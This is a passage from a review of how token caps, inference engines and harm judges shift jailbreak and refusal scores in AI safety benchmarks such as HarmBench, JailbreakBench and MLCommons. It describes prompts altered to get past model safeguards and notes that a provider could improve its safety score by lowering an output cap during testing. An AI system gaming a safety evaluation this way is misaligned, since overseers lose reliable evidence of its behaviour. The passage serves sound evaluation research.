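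Two recent capability benchmarks come close to the practice. *I-WebGenBench* (2026), which tests how well models build interactive scientific web pages, gave each model the largest output its service allowed. This was 8,192 tokens for a small specialised model, 128,000 for GPT-5.4 and 384,000 for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents, recorded who set each output limit. It sent a cap of 16,384 output tokens to five of its seven models, so a response of exactly that length from one of them points to the evaluator's limit. For the other two, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, it sent no cap and found no documented default. Any output limit on those two would have to come from another source, which the published settings do not identify.

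A product's output limit may be lower than the API's maximum. A developer can request 384,000 tokens from DeepSeek's API, but a consumer app built on the same model may stop much sooner. An evaluator who wants to follow this view strictly has to test the app or find and copy its settings.

Scores obtained this way are also hard to compare. In I-WebGenBench the largest cap is 47 times the smallest, so a difference between two models may partly reflect their services' limits. A provider could improve its safety score by lowering the cap without changing the model, then raise it again after the test.

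A cap is also a weak safeguard if the user can type "continue" and receive the rest. Single-turn benchmarks, including the MLCommons one, cannot detect this because each test ends after one response. A response cut off by the product is a valid record only of what the user received in that message.

### What current safety benchmarks specify

Maple and colleagues published their benchmark in October 2026. It tests eight open-weight models on 264 prompts, both as written and in altered versions meant to get past the models' safeguards. The main result is that the rate of unsafe responses differed between the two conditions by an average of 7.57 percentage points.

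Maple and colleagues report sending every prompt, original or altered, as an independent, single-turn conversation with the same generation settings. They record the inference parameters, decoding settings, prompt templates, software versions and dates, and they document any case where a model needed different settings. But their account does not give a token cap or a stopping rule. Authorised reviewers can examine the detailed evidence under controlled conditions, but other readers cannot tell from the reported settings whether the models had a fixed token limit or wrote until they stopped on their own.

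The missing number matters because the benchmark includes both small chat models and the reasoning model GPT-OSS 120B. Using the same settings for both versions of a prompt helps, but a cap will still cut off more responses to whichever version makes the models write longer.

Three of the large models gave fewer unsafe responses to the altered prompts than to the originals. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have failed to understand the altered prompts or recognised them as attacks, or that the judge misread the responses. Truncation could produce the same pattern. Nothing in the results indicates that it did, but publishing the length cap and the number of truncated responses would let readers check.

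Other recent work does publish its caps, and some are very low. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, allowed 200 tokens for tests of refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). That is enough to recognise most plain refusals but not to read a long answer. When a response was unscorable but seemed to be leading up to a valid answer, the researchers collected new responses until fewer than 10% of responses for that model and benchmark were unscorable. They sampled at a temperature of 1.0, so each new response could differ from the last. If the cap stayed the same, this procedure would have favoured responses that reached an answer quickly.

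*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) uses an even lower cap, 150 tokens, for the part of its evaluation based on a JailbreakBench dataset. The reasoning-model pipeline's 16,384 tokens is more than a hundred times that, although both papers report on model safety.

Official guidance has not settled the question. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluation bodies, explicitly excludes safeguard testing, including automated refusal tests, from its scope. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sought comments on draft guidance for automated benchmarks until March 2026. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

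### Where the disagreement turns

The best choice depends largely on how much the cap affects scores. If scores barely change once the cap reaches a few hundred tokens, a fixed cap is a strong choice because it takes little compute and is easy to repeat, and the realism of a full response adds little. If scores keep changing beyond that point, a fixed cap still makes results comparable, but it measures something that users don't experience.

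The size of the effect probably varies with the prompts. *TrustLDM* (2026) measured harm rates in diffusion language models, which usually fill in a text block of preset length instead of writing one token after another. Doubling the length from 128 to 256 tokens raised the average harm rate in all six prompt conditions of one test set, but the increase ranged from 3 to 29 percentage points. These models compose a response to fit the available length, so the results only loosely indicate what happens when a cap interrupts an ordinary model.

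The direction of the effect matters as much as its size. A cap lowers the ASR if it removes harmful details that a model would have given later. It raises the ASR if it removes a late refusal, or if the judge counts any text without a refusal as harmful. An evaluator could publish the score as a minimum if truncation always lowered it, but if the direction depends on the model and the judge, a shared cap could even rank two models in the wrong order.

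Evaluators also disagree about whether an unfinished response is data or missing data. For someone testing a product with its real limits, it is data, because the user received exactly that text. It is also data under a fixed budget, where the score by definition covers only the first T tokens. *GlyphBench* takes this approach, keeping truncated responses in the total, where they can still count as correct if they contain an answer.

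*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* instructs its judge of response quality not to treat truncation as a defect. A response that breaks off after some real content is therefore valid, but one that consists only of an acknowledgement is invalid, even if it looks as though the cap cut it off before the content began.

For an evaluator who wants to know what the model would have written in full, truncation leaves data missing, and rarely at random. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of an AI dental hygiene coach, 35 of the 400 responses in two test conditions were truncated, all from Qwen3-8B. Dropping them would have changed the sample for that model alone, so the researchers ran their comparison with and without them. The imbalance could be worse in a safety evaluation, because refusals are often short and compliant answers long. An evaluator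 who discards every truncated response may therefore discard mostly those in which the model had begun to comply.

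## How far the stopping point moves a score

Researchers have measured the effect of the token cap mostly on mathematics and code, where results range from no detectable change to a rise of 93 percentage points. They have tested its effect on harm scores much less. The available results suggest that harm scores shift little on average but by several points for some models.

### One model under seven caps

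The cleanest measurement comes from Verma, who ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Verma changed only the token cap between runs and kept the weights, prompts, greedy decoding and rule for finding the answer the same, so the cap accounts for the differences in the table.

| Token cap | Responses that reached the cap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
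| 16 | 100.0% | 1.36% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Of the 93-point rise, 87 points came between 128 and 512 tokens, the range in which about 96% of the responses ended. An evaluator who had tried only caps of 8, 16 and 64 tokens would have seen scores stay near zero and might have concluded that the cap hardly mattered. The truncation rate shows whether a score has stopped changing because the responses are finishing or because none of them gets close to an answer.

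With a 256-token cap, only 40.8% of the responses finished, yet 51.55% of the answers were correct. Even if every finished response was right, at least 10.75% of the problems (about 142) must have been marked correct from a truncated response. Presumably the model had already stated the answer and was still writing when it reached the cap.

Verma warns against comparing this result with the reasoning run described earlier, which scored 8.4% under the same cap, because only one of the two runs left room for an answer.

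The rule for finding the answer in a response can also move this score. Verma scored one saved set of responses, generated under the 512-token cap, with three such rules. Accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%, while doubling the cap from 512 to 1,024 added 1.14 points. The strictest-sounding rule, which takes the number after a fixed marker, gave 87.87%, but the sweep reports a strict accuracy of 92.04% at the same cap. The two experiments must differ in some other detail, which is a reason not to read much into a difference of a point or two between separate runs.

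Berriche and colleagues list an 81-point gap for GPT-5.4 on SecEval, almost as large as Verma's effect, and call it a "token-budget filter". The low score came from the rejected requests described earlier, not from shortened answers, so the gap doesn't measure truncation. The fault affected one of the ten models in the audit.

The same audit also reran all eight benchmarks with a standardised token cap, stop strings, prompts, decoding, answer extraction and scoring. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. Because all these settings were standardised together, it is unclear how much the stopping conditions contributed to the rank changes. There is a similar uncertainty in the RedSage-Bench case discussed earlier.

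### Where the decisive text lies

A judge's label usually depends on a particular part of the response. In a GSM8K solution this is the final answer, which tends to come last, while in a plain refusal it is often the first sentence. Cutting the response short can change the label only if the cut comes before the decisive text.

Which part of the output determines the label also depends on the judge's question. In the lentil soup example, cutting the output after the ingredients changed the label because the label depended on the method. If the question were only whether the model agreed to give a recipe, the opening line would be enough to answer it, and the same cut would not change the label.

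This puts a limit on how far a cap can move a score. Suppose an evaluator runs the same prompts under a low cap, T₁, and a higher one, T₂. Responses that finished under T₁ are the same under T₂, so their labels stay the same. Only the responses that T₁ truncated can change label, which gives

|S(T₂) − S(T₁)| ≤ r(T₁)

where S is the score as a share of all responses, such as accuracy or ASR, and r(T₁) is the share of responses that the lower cap truncated. In Verma's sweep, 59.2% of responses were truncated at 256 tokens, and raising the cap to 1,024 moved accuracy by 41.6 points. At 512 tokens the truncation rate was 3.0% and the remaining movement was 1.14 points.

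The error therefore cannot exceed the truncation rate, and it may be far smaller. This limit applies if both runs produce the same tokens up to the cut and the judge always gives identical text the same label. If the evaluator samples new responses for the second run, random variation adds to the error.

In their audit of truncation, Wang and colleagues multiply each model's truncation rate in each test category by the difference in pass rate between truncated and finished responses. They describe the product as a conservative upper bound on how far truncation could have shifted the result. Only one combination of model and category exceeded their threshold, with a product of 0.10. They trace it to Qwen3-30B-A3B getting stuck in loops of Unicode accent marks, which a larger cap on response length would not have fixed.

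The product is a good estimate if the truncated responses, once complete, would have passed as often as the others. Without that assumption, the error in the score can be larger than the product. Suppose the cap truncates 10% of responses, and the judge passes 80% of both the truncated and the finished ones. The product is zero because the pass rates are equal. But if only half of the truncated responses would have passed once complete, the reported pass rate is 3 points too high. The assumption is doubtful in a safety evaluation, because long responses and short ones often differ in kind. The truncation rate alone is a cruder limit, but it doesn't depend on what the missing text would have contained.

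### Larger caps with little effect

Several experiments found that many responses were truncated and that the score barely depended on it.

The control experiment in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* is the most useful of these because it includes a repeat run under the same token cap. Qwen2.5-0.5B attempted each of 1,023 mathematics problems 128 times, and a problem counted as hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts. Raising the cap from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens removed two thirds of the truncation but changed the set of hard problems no more than a repeat run did. The 95% intervals for agreement between the sets overlap heavily, at 0.864 to 0.931 across the two caps and 0.840 to 0.913 across two runs under one cap.

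This is partly because the experiment defines a hard problem as one with a success rate below 10%, so a few more completed attempts can reclassify only problems that were already close to that threshold. Many of the truncated attempts would probably have failed anyway, since a model this small tends to produce long, unsuccessful attempts at hard problems. The experiment tests only which problems fall below the threshold, so average accuracy could have changed more than the set of hard problems did.

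*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) tested whether models can tell vulnerable code from safe code. Each response was supposed to end with a verdict line. GPT-5.2 gave no verdict for 19.3% of samples with a cap of 1,024 tokens, the value in the PrimeVul benchmark's released settings. The share fell to 0.6% at 4,096 tokens and to zero at 32,768.

The model judged 90 pairs of code samples under both the lowest and the highest cap. The share it got right rose from 0.067 under the lowest cap to 0.089 under the highest, a difference of two pairs, with an interval for the difference from −0.022 to +0.067. This is only weak evidence that the cap is harmless. The model got more than nine in ten pairs wrong even under the highest cap, so its score could not fall much when a lower cap removed some verdicts.

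The token cap needed to get nearly all verdicts also varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 needed 4,096 tokens to bring missing verdicts below 1%, and DeepSeek-R1 needed 32,768. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reached the cap in 10% of samples at 32,768 tokens.

Even very large caps can leave this kind of uncertainty. In *GVS5H* (2026), a study of models that manage their own coding work in stages, Qwen3.8-27B reached a 128,000-token cap in 150 of 500 single-call runs, while GPT-5.6-Terra never reached it in 500. Raising the cap to 250,000 tokens for the Qwen model cut truncated runs to 124 and increased the share of correct solutions from 66.8% to 70.0%.

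The gain is 16 more solved runs. If the two sets of runs were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, so chance could produce a gain of this size. At the lower cap, at most 35 of the 150 truncated runs contained no code. The others had written some code before the cut, which may be why truncating so many runs lowered the score only slightly.

*CleanScore* (2026) removed the affected questions instead of raising the cap. It compares a model's score on public benchmark questions with its score on fresh versions of them. Truncation affected 25.3% of the versions for OLMo-2-7B, 14.5% for SmolLM2-1.7B and 11.3% for Phi-3-mini. Removing every question with a truncated version changed the difference between public and fresh scores by only 0.002 for SmolLM2 and Phi-3.

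For OLMo-2, the difference between the two scores went from +0.015 to −0.008. The shift is small in absolute terms, but it changed which score was higher. Truncation that lowers both scores equally leaves the difference unchanged, so the result doesn't show how far either score moved. Dropping questions also changes the sample, so the shift may come partly from which 120 questions remained.

An agent works through a task in many steps, and its token budget covers all of them. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated different budgets from recorded runs, counting a task as solved at a given budget only if the agent had solved it within that many tokens. One agent, Model E, regularly reached its limit on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, but a much larger budget improved its results only negligibly. The researchers suggest that Model E was using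 tokens without making progress.

Simulating budgets this way avoids random variation between runs, because every budget applies to the same recorded behaviour. It can't show what an agent would do differently if it knew its budget was small.

### Attack success rates

In the best-known result for safety scores, Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2024 that changing the number of tokens the tested model generates can change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30%, probably meaning percentage points. Their chart plots ASR against the number of tokens for different red-teaming methods (ways of testing a model with prompts meant to elicit harmful text).

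The figure is the largest change observed, not an average. It applies to refusal-phrase matching, which counts a response as harmful unless it contains a phrase from a list of refusals, and not to judges that assess the response's meaning. Mazeika and colleagues proposed a trained classifier partly because they considered it more robust to the token count.

In 2025, Beyer and colleagues still cited the HarmBench result as their evidence that length affects ASR. No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a full sweep of the token cap under a modern harm judge, comparable to Verma's sweep for mathematics.

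The closest substitute is a check in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), which studies open-weight models modified to refuse fewer requests. Young had 97,828 saved responses from 74 original and modified models, generated with a cap of 512 tokens. Three judges labelled each response in full, then again from its first 256 tokens alone. A lower cap does not change the tokens before the cut, so this is close to comparing caps of 256 and 512, without the variation that regenerating the responses would add.

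Responses of 256 tokens or fewer provide a check on the judges' consistency, because the judge read the same text both times. WildGuard, one of the three judges, changed its label in only 6 of 24,507 such cases, so inconsistent judging explains almost none of the shifts below. The average change covers the 42 models in Young's main set of modified models, on harmful prompts. The other columns cover all 74 models.

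| Judge and measure | Average change when reading only 256 tokens | Models with a statistically significant change | Largest significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, refusals | +0.6 points | 6 of 74 | +5.1 points |
| Qwen3Guard, refusals | +1.3 points | 22 of 74 | +8.3 points |
| HarmBench classifier, harmful responses | −1.6 points | 24 of 74 | −9.3 points |

The average shifts are small considering how much text was cut. Across all 74 models, 75% of the responses to harmful prompts were longer than 256 tokens, so truncation could have shifted a score by at most 75 points. WildGuard's refusal rate moved by 0.6 points. In most of these responses, the first 256 tokens were evidently enough to show whether the model had refused or complied. The result supports the claim that the HarmBench classifier is fairly robust to length, at least on average and in this range.

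The averages hide differences between models. Cutting responses short can reverse two models' ranking if it lowers one's harmful-response rate by 9.3 points and leaves the other's unchanged. Every statistically significant change made a model look safer, so these differences were not random errors that would cancel out over many models.

The refusal-phrase matching score changed more than WildGuard's, and in the opposite direction. On the same modified models, phrase matching counted refusals in 39.9% of the full responses and 36.0% of the shortened ones. This change is much smaller than the 30% in HarmBench, but Young's test covers only one pair of lengths, and a much shorter cutoff could change the score more.

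Many of the full responses in Young's experiment had reached the 512-token cap, so the results can't show how judges would have scored the rest. The judges also looked for refusal or an attempt at the harmful behaviour, while the MLCommons benchmark scores actionable detail. The small average changes in score may therefore not apply to judges that look for such detail.

### The same weights on different engines

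The choice of inference engine can also change a safety score by about as much as the larger shifts in Young's data. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five engines, including vLLM, llama.cpp and Ollama, with the Transformers library as a reference. They held the model weights, hardware, prompt template and token cap constant, used greedy decoding, and repeated each configuration with twelve seeds.

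The study included tests of two models on JailbreakBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B had a consistently low attack success rate (ASR), such as 2.0% on the vLLM engine. For DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, the ASR differed by 8.9 percentage points between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring engines. Its ASR on vLLM was 51.8% and varied by about 1.1 points across seeds, so repeated runs on one engine differed much less than runs on different engines.

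Pape and colleagues did not trace the causes of the JailbreakBench difference. They did so for two capability benchmarks, GSM8K and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On GSM8K the same DeepSeek model scored 78.47% with Transformers and 61.87% with Ollama. Two of Ollama's defaults explained much of the gap:

- Ollama added an extra beginning-of-sequence token to the prompt, even though the researchers had already applied the chat template. Removing it raised accuracy by 7.35 points.
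- It also applied a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written. Switching this off raised accuracy by 11.67 points.

Small numerical differences between engines accounted for other changes. Two engines can round the same calculation differently, which occasionally changes the top-scoring token and with it the rest of the response. Turning off Ollama's prefix caching, which reuses earlier computation, changed the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.54 points, or 7 questions out of 198. Unlike the two defaults, these differences did not consistently raise or lower scores.

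Pape and colleagues do not identify truncation as a cause of the 8.9-point spread, so the spread is not evidence about token caps. However, the DeepSeek model's responses on GPQA were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter with Ollama than with Transformers, under the same 32,768-token cap. Pape and colleagues note that greedy decoding can make this model repeat itself. A repetition penalty could break such a loop before the response reached the cap, so the number of truncated responses may well have differed between engines.

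Readers often can't check which engine produced a published score. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 that ran open-weight models. Of the 2,257 that provided no code, only 36% named the engine. Without that information, it is hard to attribute a difference between two papers' safety scores to their token caps, even when both papers publish the cap. An evaluator who raises the cap and switches engines in the same re-run also has trouble telling which change moved the score.

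## How harm judges read a truncated response

When Young shortened saved responses to 256 tokens, the HarmBench classifier labelled fewer of them harmful, while refusal-phrase matching labelled more of them harmful. Shortening a response can remove the harmful content that the classifier detects or the refusal that phrase matching detects.

### What different judges look for

Refusal-phrase matching does not check whether a response answers the request. In one part of the benchmark that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) report in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, phrase matching counted 144 of 150 cases as harmful, while a judge that rates the content of the answer counted 4. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 only restated the request.

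Safety classifiers, such as Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, are models trained on labelled examples. An LLM judge is a general language model that follows written labelling instructions. Either can apply a loose or a strict criterion. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) instructs its judge to count even partial compliance as compliance, so the start of an answer can be enough for that label.

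Some classifiers look for the point where harm begins, because developers use them to stop a response while the model is still writing it. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes one such classifier, Qwen3Guard-Stream, whose training labels mark a response as safe up to the first unsafe token and as unsafe or controversial from there on. The training data for *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) likewise labels each token of every unsafe response from the point where harm begins.

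Stricter judges rate how useful the answer is. StrongREJECT, a published scoring method, combines three ratings, which Nguyen and colleagues write as

z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8

Here r is 1 if the judge considers the response a refusal and 0 if not. The ratings s and c, each from 1 to 5, measure how specific and how convincing the answer is. The resulting score z lies between 0 and 1, and Nguyen and colleagues count a response as harmful if z is above 0.5.

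Averaged over the whole benchmark, the attack success rate was 68.3% with phrase matching, 20.0% with a trained classifier and 26.8% with the StrongREJECT criteria. These gaps don't come from the criteria alone, because the models wrote several responses to many test prompts and the procedures differed in how they chose among them. The classifier was sometimes stricter than the StrongREJECT-style judge and sometimes more lenient. In one part of the benchmark, the classifier counted 94 successful attacks and the judge counted 4, while in another the classifier counted none and the judge counted 56.

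Many papers leave the criterion for harm to the judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Of these, 39 used classifiers, 35 used LLM judges and 14 used phrase matching, with some overlap. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Readers therefore often have to infer from the choice of judge how a low token cap affected a published score.

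### Four responses under three judges

The direction of the error is easy to see with simplified versions of these judges. Phrase matching labels a response harmful if it contains none of the listed refusal phrases. A first-harm judge labels it harmful if it contains one harmful passage, whatever comes later. A complete-help judge labels it harmful only if it gives complete, usable help.

Suppose a model writes these four responses:

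- **Immediate refusal.** The model refuses in its first sentence and ends after 30 tokens.
- **Warning then compliance.** The model spends 150 tokens on the dangers, without using a listed refusal phrase. The first harmful passage is complete at token 200 and the help is complete at token 600, where the response ends.
- **Compliance then retraction.** The first harmful passage is complete at token 60. At token 300 the model writes a listed refusal phrase and stops, leaving the help unfinished.
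- **Long compliance.** The first harmful passage is complete at token 80. The help is complete at token 800, where the response ends.

The table compares the labels under a cap of 100 tokens with the labels for the complete responses.

| Response | Phrase matching, cut | Phrase matching, complete | First-harm, cut | First-harm, complete | Complete-help, cut | Complete-help, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
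| Immediate refusal | Not harmful | Not harmful | Not harmful | Not harmful | Not harmful | Not harmful |
| Warning then compliance | Harmful | Harmful | Not harmful | Harmful | Not harmful | Harmful |
| Compliance then retraction | Harmful | Not harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Not harmful | Not harmful |
| Long compliance | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Not harmful | Harmful |
| ASR | 75% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 0% | 50% |

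The same cut raises the ASR by 25 points under phrase matching, but lowers it by 25 points under the first-harm judge and by 50 points under the complete-help judge.

For the first-harm judge, let L be the position at which the first harmful passage is complete, or infinity if there is none. With a token cap of T,

ASR(T) = P(L ≤ T)

where P is the share of test prompts. Raising T can only add responses to this share, so a cut can lower the ASR or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

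Truncation has the opposite effect under phrase matching, where it can raise the ASR but never lower it. If R is the position of the first listed refusal phrase, or infinity if there is none, then ASR(T) = P(R > T). Raising the cutoff T can therefore only remove responses from the harmful group.

The complete-help judge follows the same formula as the first-harm judge, with L replaced by the position at which the help is complete. That position is never earlier than L, so the score takes longer to settle. In this example, phrase matching and the first-harm judge give their final scores with a cap of 400 tokens, while the complete-help judge still gives 0%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a cap long enough for one judge is long enough for another.

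These errors are measured against the same judge's label for the complete response, which may itself be wrong. Phrase matching labels the complete retracted response not harmful even though it contains a harmful passage. It would also wrongly label the second response not harmful, at both lengths, if the warning included a listed phrase such as "I'm sorry". *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), which uses a list of 30 phrases, warns of this error.

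### Judges that combine several criteria

The MLCommons benchmark gives each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for acceptance of the harmful behaviour and one for help with it. In nine hazard categories, a 2 on either score makes the response a violation, but only the help score counts for privacy and sexual content.

Maple and colleagues designed the scoring for responses that partly comply. A clear refusal gets 0 for both acceptance and help, and the judge rates every other response on both. A disclaimer doesn't cancel instructions that follow it. If the model condemns an act and then explains how to do it, the judge bases the acceptance score on the condemnation and the help score on the explanation.

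Applied to the example, these rules can move the label in either direction:

- The complete warning-then-compliance response is a violation because of the help it gives. If the cap leaves only the warning, it is not.
- If the cap cuts the long compliance before any useful detail, the help score falls, but the acceptance score may still be 2 because the model treats the request as routine. The response would then remain a violation in nine categories but not in privacy or sexual content.
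- In the retracted response, the retraction could lower the acceptance score. If the unfinished help is too general to score 2, the complete response is not a violation, but cutting off the retraction could make it one.

A low cap might therefore reduce the violation rate more for privacy and sexual content than in other categories, and a reader could mistake this for a difference in how the models treat those subjects.

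Truncation can also raise or lower a StrongREJECT score. If a complete answer gets 5 for specificity and 4 for convincingness, z is 0.875. If the cut leaves only general remarks, so that specificity falls to 2 while convincingness stays at 4, z is 0.5, just short of the threshold that Nguyen and colleagues use. Cutting off a retraction can raise the score by changing r from 1 to 0.

The threshold determines how many of these score changes also change the label. With one LLM judge that scored harm from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues found an ASR of 4.6% when a score of 3 or higher counted as a successful attack and 1.3% when only a 5 did. With a judge that scored from 0 to 10, the ASR stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% as the threshold moved, because most scores were close to 0 or 10. Small drops in score from truncation should change fewer labels with a judge like this, since few responses score near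 the threshold.

### Tests on partial responses

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, tested how much of a response a safety classifier needs. They collected 41,944 responses from seven models, and an LLM judge labelled each one by whether it complied with a malicious intent. They trained five classifiers on complete responses from part of this collection, then showed them the opening of each remaining response, from 0% to 100% of its tokens in steps of 10%.

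After 30% of the tokens, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full-response performance. Performance was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which describes how well a classifier separates harmful responses from safe ones across all thresholds. Four of the five classifiers had most of the gain after 10%. This supports the idea that compliance usually shows early, and it fits the small average changes in Young's data.

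This test cuts each response to a percentage of its length, whereas a token cap cuts at a fixed number of tokens. At 30%, the test keeps 300 tokens of a 1,000-token answer and 18 tokens of a 60-token refusal. A 300-token cap would cut the long answer to the same length but leave the refusal complete. The label also concerned compliance, so the test doesn't show when actionable detail appears.

The performance measure assesses how well a classifier ranks responses across all thresholds, but an evaluator has to choose one. Mishra and colleagues chose each classifier's threshold on complete responses and kept it for the partial ones. A classifier that gives lower risk scores to short openings can still rank them correctly but label too few of them harmful. Comparing attack success rates (ASRs) at a fixed threshold would reveal this undercount, which the ranking measure does not capture.

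*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on complete responses perform worse on incomplete ones. It presents a monitor trained for partial text that performed as well as judging whole responses, after reading 18% of the tokens on average. The monitor's macro F1 score, which reflects misses and false alarms for both harmful and safe responses, was above 0.95. Evaluators who use an ordinary judge don't benefit from this training.

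LLM judges do not always notice that a response is incomplete. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* compared scores for 35 truncated and 365 finished responses from a dental hygiene coach. All five judges scored the truncated responses lower on average for following instructions, by 0.171 to 0.684. But GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the five, scored them slightly higher on average for completeness, 0.807 against 0.781. This small difference may be chance, given only 35 truncated responses and no confidence intervals, but a judge that reliably noticed missing text should have scored them clearly lower.

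Older harm judges often accepted an incomplete answer as harmful. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) found in *AdvPrefix* that three common judges overestimated success on incomplete or unfaithful responses, but never on direct refusals.

Evaluators can give a judge written instructions for handling truncated responses. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, for example, instructs its quality judge not to treat truncation as a defect. This keeps the judge from penalising an answer for stopping mid-sentence, but the judge still can't determine whether the missing part contained a retraction or the useful detail.

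### How judges compare with human labels

A judge can also mislabel complete responses, and these errors influence the effect of truncation. Wan and colleagues gave eight judges the same 1,040 responses and compared their labels with those of one human annotator, who had labelled 48 of the responses harmful.

| Judge | Harmful responses missed, of 48 | Other responses labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
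| Refusal-phrase matching | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

The eight judges agreed on most of the responses, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. They split on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 responses that the annotator considered harmful, so the disagreements fell mostly on the cases that decide the ASR.

The choice of judge could change which of two Llama models looked safer. Human labels gave similar attack success rates (ASRs) for the two models, 4.2% and 5.0%. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The HarmBench difference did not remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI Moderation reads the response without the prompt, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Truncating such a refusal before the dangerous word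 would lower the ASR without removing any harmful help.

In Wan and colleagues' data, the HarmBench classifier missed 44% of the responses labelled harmful. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, measured a miss rate of 12% on a sample from JailbreakBench. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found a miss rate of 2.6% on 596 responses from the classifier's own validation set. The annotators used different criteria and the responses came from different models, so an error rate measured on one collection can't be assumed to hold for another. Truncated responses may differ from complete ones at least as much as these collections differ from each other.

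Gao also tested three small LLM judges with between 3 and 7 billion parameters. The judges detected between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. With a refusal sentence added before the unchanged harmful text, they reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct "harmful" labels, while the HarmBench classifier reversed 0.4%. The higher rates come from small samples, 16 responses for one judge and 47 for another. If an LLM judge gives this much weight to the opening, it may label a complete warning-then-compliance response as safe. Cutting off the compliance would then leave the label unchanged, and the score would appear stable even though both labels were wrong.

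Gao suggests multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" labels that are correct. The HarmBench classifier's precision was 0.835, so a reported ASR of 20% would become 16.7%. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful responses the judge misses. It also assumes the judge is equally precise on the responses being tested, which is doubtful if its precision was measured on complete answers and many of the new ones are truncated.

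How much judges disagree also varies by model and test method. Beyer and colleagues compared the HarmBench classifier with a StrongREJECT judge on more than five million responses. The gap between the two judges' attack success rates reached 24% for some models and 25% for some test methods. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking a judge by hand on about 100 examples for each new method.

Human labellers also disagree with each other. For the MLCommons benchmark, nine people labelled 40 responses, and their agreement was 0.88 on the final judgement but only 0.54 on acceptance and 0.63 on help. The automated judge missed 16.4% of the violations that human labellers identified. If people disagree about whether a complete response gives real help, they may disagree more when it breaks off partway.

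### Empty answers from reasoning models

Evaluators of reasoning models usually judge only the final answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), for example, labels the answer "refusal" or "compliance" and leaves out the reasoning span. If the reasoning uses up the token cap, the judge has nothing to read.

A judge that looks for harmful content will normally label an empty string not harmful. It then counts the same as a refusal in the attack success rate (ASR), although the model may have been about to comply. Plain phrase matching instead labels an empty string harmful because the string contains no refusal phrase.

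Suppose 30 of 200 responses are empty and 34 of the other 170 are harmful. If the judge treats empty responses as not harmful, the ASR is 34/200, or 17%. If phrase matching counts the empty responses as harmful and labels the rest the same way as the judge, the ASR is 64/200, or 32%. The 15-point difference comes entirely from the empty responses.

The phrase-matching judge in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* counts a response as harmful only if it has at least ten characters, and it treats provider blocks and API errors as refusals. These rules prevent empty strings from raising the attack success rate, but they record technical failures as safe behaviour. A model that produces more empty answers than another will look safer for that reason.

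The coding benchmark *GVS5H* separately records responses that reached the cap, responses without code, and refusals. Of the 500 single-call runs by Qwen3.8-27B, 35 contained no code, and none of these was a refusal. A safety evaluation that treated any missing answer as a refusal would have counted all 35 as refusals. *The Copy Ceiling* similarly recommends that question-answering evaluations detect empty responses explicitly instead of scoring them as wrong.

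If the pipeline fails to remove unfinished reasoning, the judge reads text that may weigh up a refusal, repeat the harmful request or outline an answer that the model would later have rejected. Phrase matching could find "I can't" in a sentence where the model was only considering a refusal, and a first-harm judge could flag an outline that was never meant for the user. The evaluator then reports a label for the model's reasoning as if it applied to the model's answer.

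### Text after the natural end

A run-on response contains text that a correctly configured chat service would not have shown the user. For the simplified judges, this extra text has the opposite effect to truncation. It can add a refusal phrase, which lowers the ASR under phrase matching, or a harmful passage, which raises the ASR under the first-harm judge.

For example, a model might refuse a request and then, in the run-on text, invent a user who asks again and an assistant who complies. A first-harm judge labels the whole text harmful, although the user would have seen only the refusal. In another run, the model might comply first and then refuse an invented follow-up question. Phrase matching would find the refusal and label the text not harmful.

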